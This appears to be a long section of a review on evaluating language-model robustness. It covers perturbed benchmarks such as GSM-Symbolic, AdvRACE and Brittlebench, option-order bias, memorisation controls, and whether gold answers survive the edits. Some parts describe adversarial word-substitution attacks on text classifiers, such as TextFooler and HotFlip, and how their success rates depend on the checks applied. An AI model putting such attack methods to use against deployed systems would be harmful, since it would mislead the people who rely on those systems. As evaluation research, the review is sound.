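Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed these results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on ICLR Blogposts. They begin with the spread. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $N$ problems, and the outcomes are independent, the number it solves has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)}$$

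For Gemma 2 9B, with $N = 100$ and $p = 0.791$, the standard deviation expected under this simple binomial model is 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation is only 3.0 points, probably because Gemma solves some templates nearly every time and others hardly ever.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner would not behave like a series of coin tosses, because changing the name in a problem from Oliver to Sophie should cause no variation at all in its results. They show that Gemma 2 9B does not meet this standard, but this adds little to its average accuracy. An average of 79% already means that the model makes mistakes, and the spread across sets mainly shows that these don't always fall on the same templates.

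The drop is more serious. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact even though it comes from only 100 problems. A 95% interval around Gemma's 87 correct answers runs from about 79 to 92, so even its 7.9-point drop is borderline. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

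Twenty-two of the 25 models scored higher on the originals, but this is not decisive because all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would benefit. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version also have identical GSM-Symbolic means and standard deviations, so there are fewer than 25 separate results.

A better analysis would compare each original problem with its own variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* does this for 20 open-weight models, using a statistical model that gives each question its own level of difficulty. It finds that many of the reported drops are statistically weak and attributes part of them to biases in the dataset, though it also identifies some specific ways models fail.

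One such bias is the size of the numbers. The toy template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models made mistakes in plain addition and estimated the effect of these larger ranges. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1%, compared with 86.6% for ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was 0.8 points, and its score didn't drop.

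That estimate is based on one template. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a solution with four calculations, this difference would account for about 2 points of the 7.9-point drop. Arithmetic errors therefore explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it for Gemma.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post that re-examines the paper's claims for the frontier models of 2026, expresses frustration that people still cite the paper often. The paper's claim of a general decline was already doubtful for the best models of 2024. GPT-4o's score hardly moved, and o1-mini's went up. On a harder version with two extra clauses per problem, Gemma 2 9B fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the ordinary variants. A model that only matched familiar problems should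 have scored much lower on the harder version.

### Replacing the wrong options

A tester can replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and leave the passage, the question and the right answer unchanged. Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this to RACE, a set of reading questions from examinations, in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, has four versions of the same 4,934 questions. Two have new wrong options, one adds distracting sentences, and one swaps letters inside important words.

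Si and colleagues extracted one set of wrong options from the passage. They inserted the correct answer into passages, trained an ALBERT model to find it, and then ran the model on test passages without the insertion. Because the right answers in RACE are not copied from the passage, the spans the model picked should be tempting but wrong. Si and colleagues kept three spans that shared few words with each other or with the right answer. For the other set, they used a text generator to write new options from the passage and question.

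| Wrong options | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) | ALBERT (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Generated | 56.3 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |
| Extracted | 32.9 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |

The human figures come from about 50 questions per set. People given the option to mark questions as unanswerable marked one in each altered set, so faulty questions cannot explain drops of 34 points or more.

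The printed examples are less reassuring, because in two of them the correct answer is no longer the only defensible one. In the first, the options complete a sentence that says a boy came home crying "because ...". The correct answer is "he failed in the Chinese exam", and the extracted option, "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", gives the same reason. People may reject it because it doesn't fit the sentence grammatically. The second asks what patients with rare diseases can do through social networking. The correct answer is "get emotional comfort", but the passage also supports the generated option, "find other people online".

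Extracted fragments also look different from options that an examiner wrote. Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options alone, without the passage or question. Its accuracy was 39.8% with the original options, 73.8% with extracted ones and 83.7% with generated ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Ordinary training with extracted options raised RoBERTa's score on that set from 48.8% to 89.4%, but much of this gain may come from learning to tell extracted options from original ones.

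Training on distracting sentences had a similar side effect. When the added sentence contained the question and the correct answer, an ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8%, and one trained to resist distractors scored 19.7%. The second model had learned to avoid any answer that the added sentence supported.

### Reordering the options

Reordering the answer options changes neither the question nor the difficulty of the subject, so the test isolates the effect of option order unusually well. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 language models on three benchmarks and found that they favoured certain letters, such as A. The paper attributes this mainly to the letters themselves, because models assign some letters a higher probability before taking the options into account.

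A model's preference for certain option letters can change its answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a weight of 0.4 based on its content and the best wrong option 0.3. It also gives the letter A a weight of 0.4 and each other letter 0.2, and it scores each option by multiplying the two weights. If the right option is at D and the wrong one is at A, D scores 0.08 and A scores 0.12, so the model answers A. If the two options trade places, it answers correctly. PriDe, a remedy by Zheng and colleagues, estimates the letter preference by rearranging the options of a few questions, then removes it from the model's predictions on the rest.

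Not all models prefer A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) placed the correct answer at each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D. Since D is also the last option, this design cannot show whether the models avoided the letter or the position, but printing the labels in a different order would. The average over the four positions was close to the ordinary score because the correct answers in that test were already spread fairly evenly over the letters. A model can therefore have a marked preference that its overall accuracy does not reveal.

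The way testers read the answer may exaggerate the effect. Many studies look only at the probabilities of the first token, where a preference for "A" has the most influence. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these probabilities with the answer the model writes out, and argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust at selecting answers than people think.

According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models have less position bias, and adding "Let's think step by step" reduces it for almost all models. Solved examples have mixed effects. Five examples that gave only the answer made the bias worse for some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because the correct answer letters in the examples were unevenly distributed.

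### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The new option is unrelated to the subject of the question, so a remembered link between question and answer no longer helps, and the model has to reject every other option. The phrase is also common in exams but seldom right, so a model that relies on such associations could score below chance.

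Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" works only if the other options are definitely wrong. For "What is the main purpose of the passage?", the correct answer is the best of four descriptions, and without it, the next best may be acceptable. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) therefore uses a prompt to screen questions before the replacement. According to its title, people show parallel patterns, even though they have not memorised the benchmark. Rejecting three options takes more work than recognising one, for both people and models.

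### Memorised, or merely harder

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a text almost token for token, which typically survives only small surface changes. A model that has memorised a benchmark item in this sense should get it wrong when a small change in wording changes the correct answer. But a lower score on altered items is only weak evidence of memorisation, because larger numbers, unusual names and the option "none of the others" can each make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it.

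Removing the task altogether avoids this problem. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) prints the correct answer four times, as options A to D, and asks for the letter. Because the options are identical, only a model that remembers the item could do better than always naming the most common letter. The paper uses this test to examine why models do well when they see the options without the question, and concludes that memorisation is not the reason. The test would not detect memorisation in a model trained on the items with their options shuffled.

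Another control is to edit unpublished problems in the same way. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 78% when a tester changes the numbers in published problems, and from 80% to 73% when the problems are unpublished. The model cannot have memorised the unpublished problems, so the edit itself would account for 7 points of the 12-point drop on published problems, and memorisation for the other 5. The comparison works only if the two groups of problems are alike in other ways.

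Wrong answers can also show why a model failed. If Friday's kiwi count changes from 44 to 50 and the model still answers 190, it has probably recalled the old problem, whereas an answer of 207 is an arithmetic error. Longpre and colleagues counted such repeated answers, but the published GSM-Symbolic scores don't distinguish between the two errors.

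## Brittlebench and other suites of many perturbations

A suite applies many kinds of edit to the same questions, so it can show whether a model is more robust to typing errors or to paraphrases. A test that uses one kind of edit cannot show this, and comparing separate studies doesn't help much because they use different models, questions and metrics.

### From CheckList to PromptRobust

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a practice from software engineering, where testers check a program's functions one by one. Its suite, CheckList, is a grid with a row for each capability, such as handling negation or typing errors, and a column for each type of test. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the model's answer unchanged, while a directional test makes one that should change it in a known way. A minimum functionality test uses simple new questions, usually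 made from a template.

The SQuAD tests used a large BERT model with an F1 of 93.2. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the question changed the model's answer in 11.6% of cases, and adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage changed it in 9.8%. These rates do not measure the drop in accuracy.

BERT did much worse on some of the templates. One passage reads "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor", and the question is who is not an actor. BERT answered "Mark", and it failed every test of this kind. It also failed every test in which the passage called one person more optimistic than another and the question was who was more pessimistic. These passages look nothing like Wikipedia paragraphs, but if unfamiliar text were the only problem, BERT should have been right about half the time, as if it were guessing between the two names. Failing every time means BERT answered as though the word "not"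 were missing, which is overstability.

CheckList's list of capabilities may be more useful than its software. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people experienced in language processing two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. On average, people without guidance found 2.2 serious faults, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tools found 6.2.

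Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *TextFlint*, a larger suite with 20 general edits and 60 designed for particular language tasks. They tested ten SQuAD systems, from BiDAF to ALBERT. Adding an AddSentDiverse distractor lowered the average F1 from 83.1 to 32.5. Rewording the text that contains the answer, tested on nearly the same questions, lowered it about a quarter as much, from 83.1 to 70.5. Moving the answer to another part of the passage lowered it only from 83.7 to 82.6.

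*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is an even larger collection, built by inviting researchers to contribute code in return for co-authorship. More than a hundred people contributed to the paper, which lists 117 edits and 23 filters. A filter selects items with some property, such as long questions. Contributors can submit paraphrases that are not strictly equivalent to the original, and can tag an edit as one that may alter the meaning. A tester who ran all 117 edits with the old answer key would therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

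*PromptRobust* (2023), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, edited the instructions rather than the data. A prompt for a language model often begins with an instruction such as "Answer the question using only the passage". Rewording or misspelling that instruction leaves the question and passage intact, so the gold answer usually stays correct. But every item shares the instruction, so one unlucky wording can lower the score on all of them. A test with a thousand questions and three versions of the instruction therefore still has only a small sample of instructions.

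### The edits in Brittlebench

Brittlebench edits the questions again, along with the text around them. Romanou and colleagues use 15 edits in four groups:

| Group | Edits | Default amount |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, dropped function words such as "the", spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words | Typing errors: each word has a 50% chance. Merges and splits: 30% |
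| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines before and after the text | Five at each end |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | One per prompt |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new grammar or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o | One per question |

Some of these defaults are far from ordinary use. People who retyped questions for NoiseQA damaged about 9% of the words, whereas Brittlebench's default target is about half. The edit that adds runs of spaces inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. However, the program leaves equations unchanged, and Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the edited questions for lost information (covered in a later section).

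The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting many testers use to save money.

### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to the prompt

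A model can score 67% because it always misses the same third of the questions, or because it misses different questions in different versions of the test. Romanou and colleagues separate these two cases by splitting the variance of the model's results. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $D$ the question, and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

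For item difficulty, the tester works out how often the model gets each question right across all versions, and takes the variance of those rates. For prompt sensitivity, the tester takes the variance across versions for each question separately, and averages it over the questions. An invented example has three questions in four versions:

| | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Mean | Variance across versions |
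|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Question 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Question 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Accuracy** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | |

The variance of the three question means (1, 1/2 and 1/2) is 1/18. The average of the last column is 1/6, or 3/18. They add up to 4/18, the variance of all twelve results. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for three quarters of the variance, although accuracy is the same in every version. If the model had always answered question 2 correctly and question 3 wrongly, accuracy would still be 2/3 in every version, but all the variance would come from item difficulty.

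Romanou and colleagues calculate a model's brittleness score by adding up the variance due to prompt sensitivity over all benchmarks and dividing by the total variance. The score is roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

These shares are easy to misread because they depend on the model's accuracy as well as on how often its answers change. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in every version and the other 10% correctly in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 95%, its total variance is 0.0475, and the prompt component of that variance is 0.025. The brittleness score is therefore 53%, although 90% of the answers never change. A highly accurate model has so little total variance that a few unstable questions can account for most of it.

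Romanou and colleagues also calculate the share for each benchmark, summing the variance over models. It exceeds half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominates on the other four. They attribute the high shares to saturation, meaning that many models are now about equally good at the material and differ mainly in how they handle the wording. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is very hard, and guessing would also produce a high share. A model that guesses afresh in each version of a four-option question is right about a quarter of the time on every question, so nearly all the variance falls within questions.

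Because of sampling, a model's answers can also vary between runs of an identical prompt. If $R$ denotes the run, the full formula has a third term for this variation, $\mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)]$. Brittlebench runs each prompt only once, so it counts this variation as prompt sensitivity. In the example, a model with a 50% chance of answering each of questions 2 and 3 correctly on any run could easily have produced the same table.

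Brittleness scores also depend on the choice of edits. A suite with heavier typing errors would give every model a higher score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same suite. They also don't reflect a change from one wrong answer to another, since both count as 0.

### How much accuracy the edits cost

The next table gives each model's average accuracy on the six original benchmarks and the points it lost under the most harmful edit in each group. The prompts for these results contained no solved examples.

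| Model | Original (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
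| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by a similar amount, and larger models were little more robust than smaller ones. The effect of padding varied far more between models. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, while adding five spaces did not change it.

The loss from the worst edit in a group is larger than a user would typically see. Claude's 6.49-point loss under word-level edits comes from the runs of spaces, and GPT-5's 9.32-point loss comes from typing errors. The average loss is about 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5 over all six word-level edits, and about 1.5 and 4.1 over all 15 edits. The difference between the two models is uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level edit ran from 4.2 to 10.1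 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

Outside the padding group, ten of GPT-5's twelve drops are between 3.5 and 5.7 points. Even spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude and almost nothing for most of the open-weight models. Edits this different are unlikely to have such similar effects by coincidence. The edited runs may have differed from the original run in some other way, and rerunning the original questions would help test this.

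GPT-5 was also the only model clearly harmed by paraphrases. The two Llama 3.1 models gained 2 to 3 points from them, perhaps because GPT-4o had made the questions clearer, as discussed in the section on rewording. The paraphrases did little harm to most models, but they do not show how a model would handle another person's wording of the question.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, to which these figures may not apply. GPT-5 also scored lower on the original questions than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which suggests that testing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is a poor measure of what it could do.

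### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Brittlebench's headline figure is a maximum drop of about 21 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text, a loss of about half of its correct answers.

The model may still have been able to answer many of those questions correctly. The prompt required each model to put its chosen letter inside a special answer tag, and scoring used only the letter in that tag, so a right answer without the tag scored zero. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% with quotation marks. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%, so many of the responses behind the 10.7% score probably contained no readable letter.

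This would still matter to someone whose software depends on the tag, but it is a failure to follow the format, not to understand the question. Counting the unreadable responses in each condition would separate the two kinds of failure.

The same issue arises on the two benchmarks without answer options. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both models' scores on the original problems are suspiciously low, since Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 74% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 100 GSM8K problems, though with a different prompt. Adding a persona or an emotional phrase is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic, but it could lead the model to write its answer in a form that the scorer recognises.

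On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The scores fell because the models copied the damaged words into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", where the logic is right but the code can't run. Romanou and colleagues distinguish this kind of brittleness from unstable reasoning.

### Changes in the ranking

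People often use benchmarks to decide which model is better, so an edit that changes the models' ranking matters more than one that lowers every score equally. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

With six models there are 15 pairs that could trade places, and one trade is enough to count as a change. Spearman's rank correlation shows how large the changes were. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of models,

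$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In a ranking of six models, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.94. If one model drops three places and the three below it each move up by one, the correlation is 0.66. In Brittlebench the average correlation was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, 0.82 with typing errors and 0.63 with new lines around the text. Typing errors had about the same effect as swapping three separate pairs of neighbours, while new lines changed the ranking more. Rankings were more stable when the prompt included solved examples, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.97.

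Some of these swaps would probably have happened without any edits to the questions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored less than 2 points apart on the original questions. Running the original questions a second time would show how often such swaps happen without edits.

### Two edits at once

Real messages can contain several problems at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of edits. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit. A second edit rarely undid the harm of the first, and the order of the edits mattered. These results come from one model on one benchmark, however, and quotation marks affected that model unusually badly.

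Older results from TextFlint suggest how such effects combine, although they come from other tasks. When systems had to find the names in a text, replacing those names with unfamiliar ones lowered F1 by an average of 26.7 points, and spelling errors lowered it by 13.6. Both edits together lowered it by 32.2 points, more than either alone but less than the sum of 40.3. The same was true when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the separate drops were 35.4 and 6.5 points and the combined drop was 37.7. This would be expected if the two edits often cause errors on the same items, since the second edit can't add an error where the first has already caused one.

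Gui and colleagues highlight a case that seems to contradict this, but they appear to have mixed up two rows of results. They report that the system TENER lost 45.6 points under both edits together, against 20.2 for unfamiliar names alone and 11.0 for spelling errors alone. In their main results for the same test, TENER loses 35.7 points with unfamiliar names, and the 20.2 belongs to another system, Pooled-Flair. With 35.7, the separate drops add up to 46.7 points, slightly more than the combined drop.

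### Whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive

A model that writes out its reasoning might correct a misspelt word before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's direct answers with its chain-of-thought answers. They used the three most harmful word-level edits, which were typing errors, dropped function words and runs of spaces.

| | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Drop (points) |
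|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| Chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Chain of thought made Claude more accurate overall but reduced the drop by only 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% relative reduction, but it is about 15% of the original drop. They may have divided by 2.38 instead of 2.79. With nearly 250,000 answers in the analysis, even an effect this small is statistically significant.

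The drop for direct answers is also smaller than in the main results, where the same three edits lowered Claude's score by 5.1 points on average. This could be because the comparison leaves out questions for which the program could not extract an answer, and because it pools all the questions, so larger benchmarks count for more. If the exclusion explains most of the gap, failed extraction accounts for much of Claude's apparent sensitivity as well.

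Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the edit to the question has not damaged the reasoning. They asked GPT-5 to rate each chain of thought from 0 to 100. Ratings were 2 to 3 points lower on edited questions, and chains that led to correct answers were rated higher. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer along with each chain. Although it was told to judge only the reasoning, it could easily have given lower ratings to chains that led to the wrong option. The link between ratings and accuracy is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

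### perturber and shared definitions

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that studies like these are hard to compare because each one uses its own version of the same edit. For example, a typo in CheckList's SQuAD test is a swap of neighbouring letters, while nlpaug and Brittlebench damage different shares of the words by default.

Tran's remedy is an IBM software package that applies one named edit at a time and leaves the choice of model, questions and scoring to the tester. It has 68 edits in 11 families. Besides typing errors, padding and paraphrases, these include British spellings, commas in large numbers, curly quotation marks and letters from other alphabets that look like English ones. Most of the edits follow fixed rules, so the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same result. Tran confirmed this for every fixed edit in 20 repeated runs. The package also has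 16 rewrites that call a language model, and their results can vary between runs.

Testers combine two edits by applying one to the output of the other, so the order can change the result. For example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first and then capitalising gives "Helloworld".

An optional part of the package runs ten edits with Brittlebench's own code, so that testers can compare their results with that study's. Shared definitions would remove one source of disagreement, but two studies could still choose different edits from the catalogue or different amounts of noise, and Tran deliberately provides no standard selection.

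The paper itself quotes robustness figures loosely. It gives Brittlebench's maximum drop as 12%, a figure from an earlier version. It also says that one edit reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases, but 63% is the share of cases in which the ranking of six models changed at all.

Tran's own evidence about models is a short preview of a later study, using 1,172 science questions from ARC. One edit replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it. For example, when "of" became "off" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", a model changed its answer from wind to snow. Across the models, this edit lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but it changed around fifty answers on each model.

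If all fifty were flips, a net loss of ten would mean that about 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right. A split that uneven could easily occur by chance, so the net loss is weak evidence of harm for any single model. The changes themselves are harder to attribute to chance, because the scorer compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of sampling an answer. Asking the original question again should therefore have given the same result.

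## Does the gold answer survive the perturbation?

The accuracy drops in the preceding sections are evidence of poor robustness only if the gold answers are still correct for the edited questions. To check this, a tester can have people read a sample of items, as Jia and Liang did, or use a program or a language model, which is cheaper. Researchers have audited these checks mostly on text classification, where a model gives each text a label, such as "positive" for a film review. The error rates they found do not transfer directly to question answering. A long review's label usually stays correct when a few words change, because many other words also reveal the writer's opinion, but changing one digit can change the answer to a question about a date.

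### Automatic checks

The table shows how common automatic checks can go wrong on the question "Who designed the Velden Bridge?" All the edits are invented.

| Check | Bad edit it can accept | Good edit it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| At most one changed word | "Who crossed the Velden Bridge?" | "Whose design was the Velden Bridge?" |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | "Who demolished the Velden Bridge?" | "Hwo desgined teh Veldn Brigde?" |
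| No grammatical errors | "Who paid for the Velden Bridge?" | "Who design the Velden Bridge?" |

None of these checks tests whether the gold answer is still correct. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) set four criteria for a good attack on a text classifier. The edited text must fool the model, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its label. They measured the first three automatically but argued that only people can judge the fourth. Without the fourth criterion, an attack is trivial, because a program could defeat a reading system that has to find the year of an event by replacing the year with another number.

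Some of the automatic measures were unreliable even for what they were designed to measure. BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share, gave high scores to the HotFlip attack's edits of short Yelp reviews, although people judged them to be poor paraphrases. A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences gave very high scores to incoherent strings of words. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a measure of how probable a sentence is under a language model, which agreed well with human ratings of fluency. But this measure can't detect whether an edit has changed the answer, since an altered question such as "Who paid for the Velden Bridge?" can still be a probable sentence.

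### Stricter checks and fewer successful attacks

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined how much an attack's success depends on lenient checks on the edited text. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its label. TextFooler accepts a replacement if its word vector is close enough to the original's and an encoder rates the two sentences as similar. One of its edits changed a film's description from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable for the new sentence.

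Earlier studies often asked people how similar the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after editing in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

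Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It raised the minimum similarity between word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The first three datasets in the table contain reviews. In SNLI and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Attack success, TextFooler (%) | Attack success, stricter version (%) | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter version |
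|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word vectors accounted for most of the drop in the success rate, which rose to between 53% and 87% without it. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points on every dataset, so the checker rejected few edits that the similarity limits had allowed.

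A similarity limit of 0.98 rejects many good edits as well as bad ones, so the fall from over 80% to under 20% is not the share of invalid attacks, and BERT may fail on valid synonym replacements more often than the stricter attack suggests. The limit also lets some bad edits through, since an average rating of 4 can include individual edits that people rated much lower. The experiment does show that a success rate means little unless readers know how strict the checks were. TextFooler had reported more successes than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same checks, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% with loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones.

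### What people say about the edited text

A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, so the result of a human audit depends on which of the two it checks. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) checked the label in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They had 43 crowdworkers replace single words in 170 IMDb reviews to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. Four programs attacked the same reviews. Mozes and colleagues then had other people rate the sentiment of the edited texts and compared these ratings with the original labels.

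| Source of the edits | Attack success (%) | Label still correct when the attack succeeded (%) | Label still correct when it failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 90 |
| GeneticAttack (faster variant) | 38.2 | 86 | 98 |
| BAE (replacements proposed by BERT) | 43.0 | 82 | 97 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 100 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | no failed attacks |

The original label was still correct after 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks here, although its edits to IMDb reviews averaged only 3.41 for preserving meaning in Morris and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible, because changing "ride" to "motorbike" in a long, enthusiastic review distorts the meaning but leaves the review positive. However, the studies attacked different classifiers, so the edits were not identical.

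The last two columns also show that successful attacks are a biased sample. For every attack with enough successes and failures to compare, the label was wrong more often when the classifier had changed its answer. (TextFooler's 100% is based on a single review.) The gap is widest for the human edits, probably because the workers could watch the classifier's confidence as they typed, and the easiest way to change its prediction is to change the review's actual sentiment.

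Xu and colleagues asked raters for the sentiment of the edited text without showing them the original, so the old wording could not influence their answers. They conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, and that stronger attacks keep the label less often. For HotFlip and TextFooler, though, agreement with the original label rose as the attack became stronger. With only 50 reviews for each attack at each strength, the trend is uncertain.

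Wang and colleagues cite *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of language classification tasks, on edited examples that lose their label or divide the human raters. If half the raters call an edited review positive and half call it negative, neither answer from the model is clearly an error, but a test that keeps the old label will still mark one of them wrong.

Other audits measure whether readers notice the edit. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people assessed over 3,000 texts from three classification datasets and nine attacks. They recognised 60.3% of the attacked texts as computer-altered and could often point to the exact word. Noticeability matters to an attacker who needs to deceive a human reader, but it is weak evidence of whether the gold answer still holds, since a reader can see that "Hwo desgined teh Veldn Brigde?" contains errors and still know the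 answer.

### Brittlebench and perturber ask different questions

Romanou et al. and Tran both describe their edits as semantics-preserving and used a language model to check them. The check accepted nearly every edit in one study but rejected a quarter of the word-level edits in the other.

| | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Can a reader still reliably reach the same gold answer? | Does the text still mean the same? |
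| Judge | GPT-5 with medium reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Material | 2,400 edited items from six benchmarks | 313 pairs made from six short inputs |
| Word-level edits | Typing errors, dropped function words, merged words, split words | 15 edits, including synonyms and commonly confused words |
| Word-level edits accepted | 99.8% (all but 5 items) | 74% |
| Human check | Three experts, 35 items for each benchmark and edit | None reported |

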